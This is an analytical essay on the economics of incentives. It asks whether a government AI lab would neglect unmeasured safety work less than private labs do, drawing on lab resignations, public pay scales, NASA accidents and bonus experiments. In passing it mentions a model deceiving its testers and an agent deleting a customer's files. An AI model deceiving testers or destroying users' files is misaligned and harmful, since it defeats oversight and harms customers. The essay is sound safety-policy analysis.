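David Robinson's account of OpenAI fits the multitask model fairly closely. Robinson, who led transparency work on the company's safety team, explained in The Atlantic in October 2026 why he had resigned. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes his view that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices" but were not taking enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". Staff in the multitask model are likewise neither lazy nor malicious, and neglect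 careful work because something else is more pressing. Robinson also argued that the trial and error behind OpenAI's success becomes riskier as its models become more capable, according to *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle.

But Robinson blames the pace of launches, and a lab can set an exhausting pace without paying bonuses. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning prevent a single mistake from causing a disaster. That would change how labs organise their work, but not necessarily their pay scales. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. The same week, it shelved the launch of an Astra model that had failed the company's own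 safety tests, so a safety result can sometimes stop a launch.

Earlier complaints from former OpenAI employees were more about power within the company. Jan Leike, whose alignment team had been promised a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, resigned in 2024, saying the company had prioritised "shiny products" over AI safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) that people focused mainly on the safety of AGI were "being increasingly marginalized". If he was right, choosing safety work harmed a person's career at OpenAI, which gave staff an incentive to avoid it. But he linked the change partly to the removal of three safety-focused board members in 2023, and managers who lose an argument about safety can be marginalised however measurable their work is.

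The 2026 departures are weaker evidence about incentives. At least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026), and their reasons varied. One of them, Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, published a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". Later in the year, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns, as Curi reports. Their support shows that the disagreement was widely shared, and suggests that they didn't expect to lose their jobs for criticising the company in public.

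Departures could still reduce safety work, even without any change in rewards, if less concerned people replace those like Sharma and Coxon. In the earlier example, the researcher with weak motivation for safety did no safety work at the private lab. But public resignations are a biased sample of what staff think, because people who are content with their lab, or leave it for more money, rarely publish essays about it.

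OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is harder to interpret because the company and the researchers gave different accounts of it. According to Curi, OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information and breaking the "deep level of trust" it needs to keep its systems safe. The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, disputed this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). The Associated Press also reported that Korbak understood OpenAI to be objecting to the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and considered talking to METR part of the job. In the same report, OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

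If Korbak's account is right, OpenAI severely penalized a safety researcher for something that was part of the job, whereas if OpenAI is right, it enforced a confidentiality rule that could apply equally to capability staff. In a letter that the Associated Press described, the three wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement on safety. The effect on remaining staff depends on which account they believe, and a researcher who believes Korbak's may avoid outside evaluators even if OpenAI's is accurate. That would weaken safety work through fear of punishment, which better rewards for unmeasured work would not remove. A government lab could create the same fear by treating more of its work as secret.

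### Where private labs reward safety work

Private labs also publish safety research, some of it embarrassing to them, which we would not expect from the first premise. For example, Google disclosed the small training run described earlier in its October 2026 safety report on its own models. Google's staff had to look for the problem, and the company had little to gain commercially by disclosing it. Publication also gives safety researchers a visible record, which helps their careers. But a published paper is a measurable result, so it is better evidence that labs reward safety findings than that they reward looking for problems.

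Customers reward some safety work too. A company that uses an AI agent to manage its files will pay more for one that doesn't delete them, and will probably notice if the agent does. Preventing such deletions is safety work with a high s, so a strong commercial incentive increases it. Customers have much less influence over faults they never see, or that harm someone else.

Researchers have unusual power over their employers because few people can do their jobs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised, according to Curi. Staff also told Curi that they had helped move the company towards supporting regulation, though a spokesperson attributed its positions mainly to how fast its technology was advancing. Researchers can probably use this influence to insist on time for safety research if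 they want it, but they could also use it to get more computing power for capability work.

Anthropic also matches some of the shares its staff donate to charity. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes the cost as a surprise in the figures the company showed prospective investors. Matching helps a company recruit people who want to do good with their money, some of whom may want to fund safety research elsewhere. But it also ties their giving to the share price. If a researcher pledged $5 million of shares and Anthropic matched them in full, a 1 per cent fall in the price would cost the charity $100,000. The employees who care most about safety would then have an unselfish reason to want the company to grow.

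## How weak the incentives in a government AI lab would be

A government lab could not give its researchers shares in a trillion-dollar company, but shares seem to do little to reward an ordinary private researcher for capability work. Reputation, computing power and deadlines probably matter more, and a government lab can have all three. Comparing pay packages is therefore not enough to support the claim's fourth premise, that a government lab would reward measurable output only weakly. Economists have several explanations for weak incentives in government, and an AI lab fits some of their assumptions better than others.

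### Several principals at once

A national AI lab would probably answer to more than one principal. A commerce department might want useful products, a defence department might want hacking tools, and legislators might want assurance that nothing will go wrong. Dixit showed in *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations* (1997) that principals who set rewards separately give weaker incentives than a single principal who shared all their goals would.

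Suppose two officials can each reward or penalise the researcher. One cares only about her benchmark score, and the other only about how often the model refuses harmful requests, which is also easy to measure. Each unit of either result is worth a dollar to the official who wants it. With the earlier numbers (k = 0.5 and rσ² = 0.2), a single employer who valued both results would pay her 77 cents per unit of each. Acting separately, each official pays 81 cents per unit of the result he wants and deducts 19 cents per unit of the other, because work on the other task leaves her less energy for his. She therefore receives a net 62 cents per unit of each result.

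In Dixit's model, n principals have the same effect as an agent who is n times as averse to risk. If the second task is the odd transcripts, which nobody can score, the formula for the reward on the first becomes

α = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + n·rσ²(1 − k²))

where B₁ and B₂ now add up what all the principals gain. With both at 1, α falls from 0.43 with one principal to 0.29 with five and 0.20 with ten.

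This mechanism depends on luck and risk aversion, so if rσ² is zero, ten principals pay exactly what one would. As we saw with the one-task model, the evidence that employers weaken incentives when results are risky is poor, so we shouldn't rely heavily on a result that multiplies the same effect. The mechanism also requires that the principals fail to coordinate. *Incentives in Common Agency* describes a scheme in which they check some of the agent's work only after certain results, and shows that this can restore strong incentives if people become less averse to risk quickly enough as they get richer. Officials who all wanted to beat China might coordinate without such a scheme.

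The officials would also mostly reward the lab's director, through budgets and public praise or criticism. The model allows a director who faces weak incentives to give the staff strong ones.

### Missions and careers

Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, traces weak bonuses in government to unclear goals. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency has to reduce pollution at a reasonable cost to industry. Even if both could be measured, nobody has settled how much each should count. A national AI lab would have the same problem if the law told it to build the most capable models it safely could. A government agency also has no share price to reflect its reputation for quality, and there is often no close counterpart to compare it with.

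Tirole regards these as differences of degree, and suggests that career concerns may matter even more in government than in business because formal incentives are weaker there. An official may want to impress voters, superiors or a future private employer. This motivates her only if they can see her results and the results reveal something about her talent. She must also care enough about the future and not find the effort too burdensome.

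In Holmström's model of career concerns, output was the sum of talent, effort and luck. Tirole instead multiplies talent by effort, so an official's results reveal her talent only if she tries. If everyone assumes that she neglects a task, they learn nothing about her from her results on it, and she has no reason to work on it. If they assume instead that she works hard at it, poor results make her look untalented, so she does work hard. With average talent of 1, disutility equal to half the square of effort and no discounting, she puts in either no effort or one unit, depending on what others expect. She would be happier putting in none, since employers who expect the effort don't pay her any more for it on average.

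An official with two tasks might pursue one, pursue the other or split her time. Tirole calls her mission fuzzy when outsiders don't know which she has chosen. They then give her less credit for success and less blame for failure. In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole find that pursuing several missions weakens officials' incentives, especially when outsiders are unsure which missions an agency is pursuing.

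A national AI lab with vague instructions could fit that description, which would support the claim. In the earlier model, a researcher with less to gain from visible capability work does more safety work, if she cares enough about it. But the strongest support would then come from a lab whose purpose nobody could explain, and few governments would deliberately set up such a lab.

However, a government lab with a clear mission to build the best AI might neglect protective work even if it paid no bonuses. Tirole quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who wrote that an agency with a strong mission gives "perfunctory attention, if any at all" to tasks outside it. Wilson's examples include diplomats who take little interest in embassy security and intelligence officers who worry too little about counterintelligence. When these protective tasks succeed, usually nothing visible happens,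 much as when a search of the transcripts finds no fault.

An agency could instead make safety its mission. Dewatripont and colleagues find that professional standards give an agency a sense of mission, and that specialisation strengthens its officials' incentives. But officials still have career reasons to favour visible findings. Tirole gives the example of the US Federal Trade Commission, where lawyers emphasise the legal side of a case to impress law firms, and economists emphasise the economics to impress universities and consultancies. Researchers at a government lab who hoped to move to Anthropic or OpenAI would have a similar reason to choose work that those companies could see.

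### Governments and the promise of weak rewards

*Incentives in Markets, Firms, and Governments* (Acemoglu, Kremer and Mian, 2007) explains why a private employer might be unable to weaken strong incentives that it knows are doing harm, and why a government might be able to.

In the model, teachers divide their effort between real teaching and test drill, which raises scores without helping the children. Parents can't observe either kind of effort. They judge a teacher's ability from her pupils' scores and pay her accordingly the following year, so she has a reason to raise the scores now. For simplicity, the benefit to a child in the table is twice the square root of the real teaching effort, and drill raises scores as effectively as real teaching does. The career incentive is how much one more point now adds to her later pay.

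| Career incentive | Real teaching | Test drill | Benefit minus cost of all effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

In the model, if a competitive market produces an incentive of 0.8, everyone would do better at 0.5. A school could reach that level by putting teachers into teams and publishing only each team's average score, which divides each teacher's career incentive by the size of the team. But a head who can see individual scores gains by quietly rewarding the teachers who raise the average most, which restores the strong incentives. This part of the model fits private AI labs well because managers can usually see who improved a benchmark score and can reward them with extra computing power without outsiders knowing.

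In the government version, a politician runs all the schools and wants voters to think she is able. Scores also rise and fall because of shocks common to every school, such as a hard test. Parents choosing between private schools can remove that effect by comparing them, but voters have no other national system to compare theirs with. They therefore give the politician less credit for a good year, and she has less reason to push her teachers. If her ability affects scores one for one and there is no discounting, her career incentive is 0.5 when the variance of the common shock equals the variance of politicians' ability. The incentive is 0.2 when the shock's variance is four times that of ability, and 0.8, the same as in the market, when it is a quarter of that of ability.

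Elections weaken her incentive further. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a politician may lose office for reasons unrelated to schools. If the chance of that is 40 per cent, an incentive of 0.8 falls to 0.48. They warn that incentives could become too weak in an unstable political system, and the last two rows of the table show how that can happen. A government that reduces the incentive from 0.8 to 0.1 removes nearly all the drill but leaves everyone worse off.

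In an AI lab, the equivalent of drilling for a test is training an AI model on problems that resemble a benchmark. The economic model therefore gives a reason to expect a government lab to game benchmarks less, but it doesn't include a neglected safety task that could receive the freed effort. As with Baker's distorted measures, weaker rewards reduce both useful and useless effort.

An AI lab's results are also much easier to compare than a national school system's. A government lab's model would be tested on the same benchmarks as models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the leading Chinese labs, and newspapers would print the scores. If AI progress sped up everywhere, voters could see that and judge the lab against it. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that competition between local school districts weakens their argument in the same way, though they expect this competition to matter less than competition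 between private schools.

Acemoglu, Kremer and Mian also expect government to do worse than firms when politicians can do a lot to change results and have much to prove. In an earlier draft, *Incentives in Markets, Firms and Governments* (2004), they considered the opposite case, in which a politician affects results only through the incentives she gives to staff. She can then easily promise weak incentives. A routine public laboratory might come close to that case, but a national AI project would not if the president had launched it personally and decided how many chips it received.

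### Pay and job security in public AI bodies

The existing employers most like a government AI lab are government bodies that test frontier models without building them. The UK's AI Security Institute says in its job adverts that most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, depending on the role's scope and the applicant's experience. It also contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary to a pension.

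Ordinary civil-service pay for a researcher would not reach £145,000, so the AI Security Institute adds an allowance. It has offered research scientists £105,000 to £115,000 at Level 5, including £55,805 in base salary, and £125,000 to £135,000 at Level 6, including £68,770 in base salary. At Level 7 the total is £145,000, including a £76,230 allowance, according to IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*. The institute describes this "technical talent allowance" as part of a person's normal salary. The allowance raises pay, but it is tied to the grade, so researchers already in the job don't earn more of it with each extra result.

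The prospect of promotion, however, can give someone on a modest pay scale a stronger reason to produce visible results than a large shareholding does. Suppose a researcher earns £130,000 at Level 6 and expects to stay for five years. A success that everyone notices might raise her chance of immediate promotion to Level 7, which pays £15,000 a year more, by ten percentage points. Her expected gain over the five years would be £7,500. The ten percentage points are only a guess, but the Anthropic employee in the earlier example gained only about $79 from her shares for a month's useful work.

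Her job prospects outside the lab may matter even more. If an impressive result raised her chance of a private job paying an extra £500,000 a year by one percentage point, it would be worth an average of £25,000 to her over five years. Staff at a government lab that recruited from the same small pool of people as private labs would therefore face some of the same incentives. The effect would be weaker if the work was secret, or if staff had to wait a long time before joining a private company.

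The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal limits keep most salaries there below about $200,000. But NIST has long used broad pay bands in which annual raises depend partly on performance ratings, and it can pay bonuses. Its formal incentives are probably stronger than those of an agency where pay rises mainly with length of service.

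Job protection limits another incentive, the fear of dismissal. This can make people lazy, but it also lets a researcher report an unwelcome fault without risking her income. Protection for US federal workers has weakened since 2025. The Trump administration dismissed thousands of recently hired federal workers still on probation, including some at NIST. In February 2026 the federal Office of Personnel Management issued a final rule creating a category called Schedule Policy/Career, which removes many appeal rights from career staff in posts that influence policy. The office expected the rule to cover about 50,000 people, roughly 2 per cent of the federal workforce. The category might well exclude a researcher who reads transcripts, but it might include the official who decides whether a model is safe to release.

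The same office told agencies in 2025 to give no more than about 30 per cent of senior executives the top ratings. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, incentives are weaker when people are not compared with one another, and such a quota restores some of that comparison by making executives compete. An executive with a product to show would probably have an advantage over one whose safety team had found nothing wrong.

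Dixit reviewed the theory and case studies of public employment in *Incentives and Organizations in the Public Sector* (2002), with particular attention to schools and training. Government AI bodies have a very short record, and their pay scales show little about how hard their staff work, so judging effort requires evidence from other public employees.

### Laboratories run by contractors

A government AI lab might not employ civil servants. Contractors run 16 of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories and employ the scientists who work there. These laboratories are an obvious place for a national AI project because they already have large computers and staff with security clearances. Schneier and Sanders cited them as a model for a nationalised OpenAI or Anthropic. Gibbons reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" during a visit to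 Oak Ridge National Laboratory in February 2025.

The government pays a laboratory's costs and adds a fee, most of which the contractor that runs it has to earn. At the nuclear weapons laboratories, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) sets goals each year for the weapons programme, science, operations and leadership, and rates the contractor on each at the end of the year. Under the rules long used for such fees, an "excellent" rating earns 91 to 100 per cent of the money available for a goal, "very good" earns 76 to 90 per cent, "good" earns 51 to 75 per cent, "satisfactory" earns at most half, and "unsatisfactory" earns nothing.

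The department's science laboratories use a slightly different method. The science score sets the share of the fee, which is then multiplied by the score for management and operations. If excellent science earned the full fee but poor operations had a multiplier of 60 per cent, the contractor would receive 60 per cent of the fee. If the raters notice the danger, this protects safety better than adding up separate scores, because brilliant research can't compensate for a dangerous site.

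The government can punish a visible failure severely. In 2014 Los Alamos National Laboratory was under pressure to clear radioactive waste from its site. After a wildfire came close in 2011, the lab had agreed with New Mexico to remove 3,706 cubic metres by the end of June 2014. Workers packed some of the waste with a wheat-based cat litter instead of the usual clay. On 14 February 2014 one drum overheated and burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground store in the same state. The accident exposed workers to low levels of radiation and stopped the plant from taking waste for about three years.

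The NNSA cut the fee of the contractor, Los Alamos National Security, to about $6 million out of a possible $63 million. It also refused to extend the contract by a year and took back an extension the company had already earned. The fee was small compared with the laboratory's budget of more than $2 billion, but it was most of what the contractor's owners stood to gain from running the lab. Civil-service pay has no comparable penalties, so the fourth premise looks doubtful for a contractor-run lab, at least at the level of the organisation.

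A large penalty for accidents doesn't necessarily make the contractor careful. Suppose an extra check would delay a milestone worth $2 million in fees and cut the chance of a serious accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If an accident costs the contractor $57 million, the check saves it $570,000 on average, so it loses money by checking. The penalty would have to exceed $200 million for the check to save the contractor money, but the NNSA could take away at most $63 million in fees. Losing the contract would add to the penalty, but the harm from a dangerous AI system could be arbitrarily larger.

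Anyone could count the cubic metres of waste that had left Los Alamos, but there was no score for checking whether a new packing material would react with the waste. The deadline alone could explain why this check was neglected, even without the fee. Few of the people who packed the drums would have received any of the fee.

### NASA's deadlines

NASA provides clearer cases of deadlines displacing safety work where there were no individual bonuses. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. The presidential commission on the accident, led by William Rogers, found that the effort to fly more often had strained the whole programme.

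The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against flying because cold could stiffen the rubber seals. They wanted a temperature of at least 12°C, and the forecast was below freezing. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The company had a commercial interest in satisfying NASA, which was its main customer for boosters and was considering a second supplier, but the managers gave way without being promised a bonus for launching on time.

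Before Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, NASA's leaders had committed the agency to launching a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that managers had a computer screensaver counting down to that date. Foam had struck the shuttle's wing during launch, and engineers asked for images of the damage while it was in orbit, but managers did not get them. The board concluded that schedule pressure had influenced the programme's decisions, and that engineers had been required to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

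Those requests resemble the investigation of the odd transcripts, since images of an undamaged wing would have looked like wasted effort. A missed launch date would have been obvious to Congress and the press. The managers' civil-service salaries gave them no direct reason to put the schedule first, but their superiors had told them it mattered.

We can't infer from two accidents how often deadlines cause neglect, because investigators study the flights that ended in disaster, not the many that met similar deadlines safely. Both inquiries also found other causes, including poor communication and a habit of accepting damage that had been harmless before. The accidents are still good evidence that pressure for measurable results can be strong even when pay incentives are weak.

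### A race with China

A race with China could give a government AI lab the same kind of deadline. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that an American government project would probably aim mainly to reach AGI before the country's adversaries. That is a much clearer mission than most agencies have. The race would also let voters compare the lab with its foreign rivals, so a politician would no longer benefit from the uncertainty that weakens incentives in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

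In the earlier worked example, the researcher's safety work rose from 0.33 units at the private lab to 0.87 at the government lab. If a political deadline added as much pressure for capability work as raising α by 0.6, her safety work would fall to 0.47 units, erasing three-quarters of the gain from weaker pay incentives. She would still do more safety work than at the private lab, as long as the private lab faced no such pressure from the same race.

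The best argument that a single national project would face less pressure to race is that it would have no rival companies at home. Forethought agrees that domestic racing would probably fall, but perhaps by less than it seems, because regulation could also slow down competing companies. Combining the country's chips might also increase its lead over China, which would give the project more room to slow down later.

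Forethought gives several reasons why this might not happen. China might respond by centralising its own AI development, and bureaucracy might slow the American project. A project that won public support by promising to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause, even with a larger lead. This last possibility would weaken the claim most, because the project could gain time for safety research but be less free to use it.

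How the project handled its deadlines might therefore matter more than whether it had a foreign rival. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project must make a positive case that its systems are safe before each new stage of development. This would put the burden of proof on managers, whereas at NASA, engineers who doubted the shuttle's safety had to prove to managers with a launch date that it was unsafe. An unfinished investigation of the transcripts would then hold up the schedule. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants leaders to remain willing to give up the race if they find that they can't win it safely, which would be very hard for a president who had publicly promised a date.

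## Evidence that rewards draw effort away from unmeasured work

Testing the multitask model requires measuring work that the employer couldn't measure. If a manager could see that a researcher had stopped investigating transcripts, the researcher would have a reason to continue. Some economists have measured such work using information the employer never had, such as the results of secret inspections or patient deaths years later. Their evidence comes from factories, universities, schools and emergency care, not AI labs, and their findings differ considerably on how much unmeasured work suffers when measured work pays better.

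### Bonuses for quantity when nobody checks quality

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, came closest to reproducing the 1991 model in a real workplace. They offered Chinese factory workers a bonus for quantity while hidden inspectors checked quality. According to an earlier, longer version (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015), the 126 workers packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS equipment at five firms in Fujian province. Managers counted each worker's output, but they inspected at most 5 per cent of the products and didn't record who had made them. The hidden inspectors checked every product and knew who had made it.

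After a baseline day, each worker had one day with a bonus and one without, in random order. On the bonus day she earned extra for each item above an hourly target, which was on average 24 per cent above normal output. In one session the bonus added about 40 per cent to an average worker's pay. On the day without a bonus she got only a letter thanking her for her hard work.

Some of the factories normally paid a flat hourly wage and others paid by the piece. The table gives the raw averages. The defect rate is the share of possible mistakes that a worker actually made.

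| Usual pay | Items per hour, letter only | Items per hour, bonus | Defect rate, letter only | Defect rate, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat hourly wage | 89.4 | 117.1 | 2.37% | 3.16% |
| Piece rate | 575.5 | 594.7 | 0.123% | 0.125% |

After allowing for differences between workers, Hong and colleagues found that the bonus raised the hourly-paid workers' output by 29 per cent and their defect rate by 97 per cent. It raised the piece-rate workers' output by 3.7 per cent, with no statistically significant change in defects. Speed alone doesn't seem to explain the extra defects, because the thank-you letter raised the hourly-paid workers' output by about 21 per cent over the baseline and the same analysis found no increase in their defect rate.

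I would treat the 97 per cent figure with some caution. It comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate, but a worker made no mistakes in about a quarter of the hours observed, and zero has no logarithm. The researchers therefore added a tiny number to every rate, which means that going from no mistakes in an hour to one counts as an enormous increase. They report that changing the size of the added number made no difference to their conclusions, but the raw defect rate rose by only about a third.

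The result for piece-rate workers is also less reassuring than it looks. The regression estimated a rise about half as large as the one for hourly-paid workers, but so imprecisely that the true effect could easily be zero. The factories, not the researchers, had also chosen how each group was usually paid. They had set pay to suit their main products, so the two groups were doing different jobs. Bartel (2017), in the research review *Multitasking at work*, takes the contrast between the groups as a sign that such results are hard to generalise.

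There is still a good theoretical reason to expect the contrast. Under the quadratic cost function used earlier, a given increase in α changes a researcher's effort by the same amount whatever the starting value of α. Hong and colleagues assume instead that her marginal cost rises faster the harder she works. If the marginal cost of measured effort t is t², and nothing else affects her choice, she sets t = √α. Adding 0.2 to α then raises her effort by 0.45 if she started on a flat salary (α = 0), but by only 0.10 if she started with an α of 1. Under further assumptions about costs, the same increase also causes a smaller loss of unmeasured effort when α starts higher.

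A government lab that paid flat salaries would start in the same position as the hourly-paid workers. If it then added a narrow bonus, say for passing a benchmark threshold by the end of the year, benchmark work might increase greatly and unchecked work might fall noticeably. The same bonus would probably change much less at a private lab whose staff already chased scores. So a small bonus could undo a disproportionately large part of the government lab's advantage. This assumes that promotion and outside job offers haven't already given the civil servants strong reasons to raise scores. If they have, the bonus would do less damage, but only because the staff would already be neglecting the transcripts.

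The factories probably gained from the bonus. If each item could have only one defect, the hourly-paid workers made about 28 more items an hour and 1.6 more defects. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, an employer would gain unless one defect did enough harm to cancel the benefit of about 17 good items. A misplaced label on an alarm is unlikely to do that much harm. A missed sign that a model is deceiving its testers could easily do more harm than 17 benchmark improvements do good, so an AI lab might lose by accepting more errors in exchange for more output.

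Workers seem to take more care when someone can trace poor work back to them. Hossain and List had earlier tried a quantity bonus in one of the same factories, on tasks whose quality managers could observe, and Hong and colleagues report that the bonus did no detectable harm to quality. In Edward Lazear's study of workers paid a piece rate to fit car windscreens, anyone who fitted one badly had to redo it at their own expense.

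The closest example to reading transcripts is academic peer review. Chetty, Saez and Sándor paid referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to submit their reports before a deadline. According to Hong and colleagues, the reports arrived much sooner, and the recommendations to the editor, who knew the referees' names, were as good as before. But the comments to the articles' authors, who did not know the names, became slightly shorter. A safety researcher, like a referee writing to the editor, may have a reader who knows who she is more often than the multitask model assumes. Her manager may not know what a search of the transcripts was worth, but a colleague who reads her notes can tell whether she searched carefully.

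### Research incentives and teaching at a university

A professor's work is more like work in an AI lab than packing clocks is. Publications are easy to count, but good teaching is harder to measure. *Multi-Task Agents and Incentives* (De Philippis, 2021) studies what happened when professors faced stronger incentives to do research, using a natural experiment (a change that happened for reasons unrelated to the study). The professors moved effort from teaching to research, as the 1991 model predicts for tasks that compete for effort.

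The stricter requirements also tended to make weaker researchers leave. De Philippis estimates that better researchers also tend to be better teachers, so those who left were weaker teachers too. The average effect on the university's teaching is therefore ambiguous.

Suppose a department has ten professors. Seven score 70 out of 100 for teaching and three score 50, so the average is 64. After the department strengthens its research incentives, the seven drop to 66. The other three leave, and their replacements also score 66, so the average rises to 66. Everyone who stayed teaches worse, but a dean who looked only at the average would conclude that research incentives had improved teaching.

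A government lab might face the reverse problem, in which weaker rewards lead each researcher to do more safety work but make it harder to keep the most able people. In the earlier example with a substitution rate of 0.5, safety effort rose from 0.33 units to 0.87, so staff would have to be about 62 per cent less productive per unit of effort to cancel the gain. With a substitution rate of 0.1, safety effort rose only from 0.86 to 0.94, and a drop in productivity of about 9 per cent would cancel it. Losing able people would reduce safety work only if people who are good at capability work are also good at safety work. That seems likely, since both need people who can run experiments on large models, but it's a guess.

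Researchers may also switch between capability and safety work more easily than professors switch between research and teaching, because the skills and equipment overlap so much. That would make substitution larger in a lab than in a university. Students also notice a badly prepared lecture, which gave professors some reason to protect their teaching. A safety researcher reading transcripts alone might not have a similar reason to protect that work.

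### Test drill in Kenya and real learning in India

Teachers were Holmström and Milgrom's leading illustration, and two experiments with teacher bonuses produced quite different results. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya, 50 of which a charity had chosen at random for a two-year prize scheme. Teachers at the schools with the best or most improved exam results won suits, tea sets or bed linen worth 21 to 43 per cent of a month's salary. The charity gave pupils who missed the exam very low scores so that schools wouldn't push weak pupils out.

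By the second year, the schools in the scheme scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the formula that determined the prizes. About two-thirds of that gain came from persuading more pupils to sit the exam. Exam scores rose by about 0.14 standard deviations, a marginally significant estimate. The charity also gave pupils a separate exam that had no link to the prizes and used mostly fill-in-the-blank rather than multiple-choice questions, and the scheme's effect on those scores was close to zero.

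The teachers' behaviour fits these results. They held more test-preparation sessions but were absent from school as often as before, about a fifth of the time. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework, but their pupils reported no more than pupils at other schools. Researchers at an AI lab might similarly overstate how much safety work they were doing if the lab asked them.

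This is a clear case of teaching to the test, but not of effort substitution. Glewwe and colleagues found no fall in the outcomes the prizes didn't reward, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest fall or gain. Teachers in the area usually gave test preparation in the evenings, at weekends or in the holidays, so the extra sessions probably came out of their free time. The exam score was a distorted measure in Baker's sense. Ending the prizes would have given the teachers back some free time but wouldn't have improved their lessons.

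Other school schemes have also produced distortions. Glewwe and colleagues cite Daniel Koretz's estimate that a Kentucky programme raised scores by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined teachers' rewards, but by much less on another test. They also cite David Figlio and Joshua Winicki's finding that school districts in Virginia served higher-calorie lunches on the days of important tests.

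In an Indian experiment, teacher bonuses also improved results in subjects they did not reward. In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) randomly assigned 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh to bonuses for individual teachers, bonuses shared by the whole school, or no bonus. The average bonus was only about 3 per cent of a year's salary. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language, the two subjects that determined the bonuses. They also did significantly better in science and social studies, which did not affect the bonuses. Teachers' attendance did not improve, but they taught more when they were at school.

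Muralidharan and Sundararaman use a version of the multitask model to explain when a bonus helps pupils and when it harms them. A teacher divides her time between good teaching and test drill. The effect of a bonus depends on how much good teaching she would do without it and how much less pupils learn from an hour of drill. Suppose an hour of good teaching is worth 1, an hour of drill is worth 0.5, and a bonus leads every teacher to do eight hours of pure drill, worth 4. The bonus then harms the pupils of a teacher who would otherwise have done six hours of good teaching, worth 6, but helps the pupils of one who would have done only two. If an hour of drill were worth 0.9, the eight hours would be worth 7.2, and the bonus would help both teachers' pupils.

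They argue that India may have met both conditions. An earlier survey had found that a quarter of the country's teachers were absent on any given day and fewer than half were teaching. Exams are also so central to Indian schooling that preparing students for them may not differ much from teaching well.

Kenyan teachers were absent nearly as often, though, so spare time can't be the whole explanation. Glewwe and colleagues suggest several others, including differences in teacher training and India's use of individual bonuses for some teachers. Individual bonuses did work better in India, raising scores by 0.28 standard deviations after two years, but shared bonuses still raised them by 0.15. Kenyan teachers could also win unusually easily by getting more pupils to take the exam. And some of the Indian gains in science and social studies might reflect better technique on multiple-choice questions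 rather than better understanding.

Researchers at a frontier lab probably have little effort to spare, like the teacher who was already giving six good hours. David Robinson, for instance, complained that his hard-working colleagues at OpenAI were sprinting between launches. In that case, stronger rewards for benchmark scores would help safety only if benchmark work taught researchers a good deal about how models behave, as exam preparation may have taught Indian children science.

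### Public hospitals and private ambulances

A public employer can create strong incentives without paying bonuses, as England's National Health Service (NHS) did. From 2000, under a policy that became known as "targets and terror", the government set targets for waiting times, published each hospital's results and threatened the managers of poorly performing hospitals with severe sanctions. The longest permitted wait for planned treatment fell from 18 months in 2000 to 6 months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to the Office of Health Economics commentary *You Don't Always Get What You Want*.

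Propper (2008) compared England with Scotland, which had the same kind of health service but no such target regime. The proportion of people who had waited more than 6, 9 or 12 months fell in England relative to Scotland. The estimates differed between published and unpublished data, but both showed a relative fall in England. Hospitals might have met the targets by neglecting other work. Researchers found no apparent decline in the parts of hospital care that were monitored less closely, although they could check only what had been recorded.

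The Institute for Government's *Targets alone will not solve the NHS backlog* reports good evidence that a four-hour target in emergency departments substantially reduced deaths. A study by Gruber, Hoe and Stoye found that when a strict limit on emergency waiting times took effect, doctors admitted more patients to hospital and mortality fell by 14 per cent. Prompt treatment is a large part of good emergency care, so staff who chased the target were mostly doing what patients needed. Benchmark scores are much less closely tied to whether a model is safe.

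*Designing Incentives for Multitasking Agents* (Tebaldi, Paternollo and Veiga, 2025) develops a statistical model of people who earn rewards for reaching measurable goals in several tasks that affect one another. It applies the model to the Quality and Outcomes Framework, an English payment scheme for family doctors. The model estimates doctors' costs and preferences from changes in their contracts, and estimating the substitution rate in a lab would take roughly the same approach. But the model relies on measurable goals, and a search for unknown faults doesn't have one.

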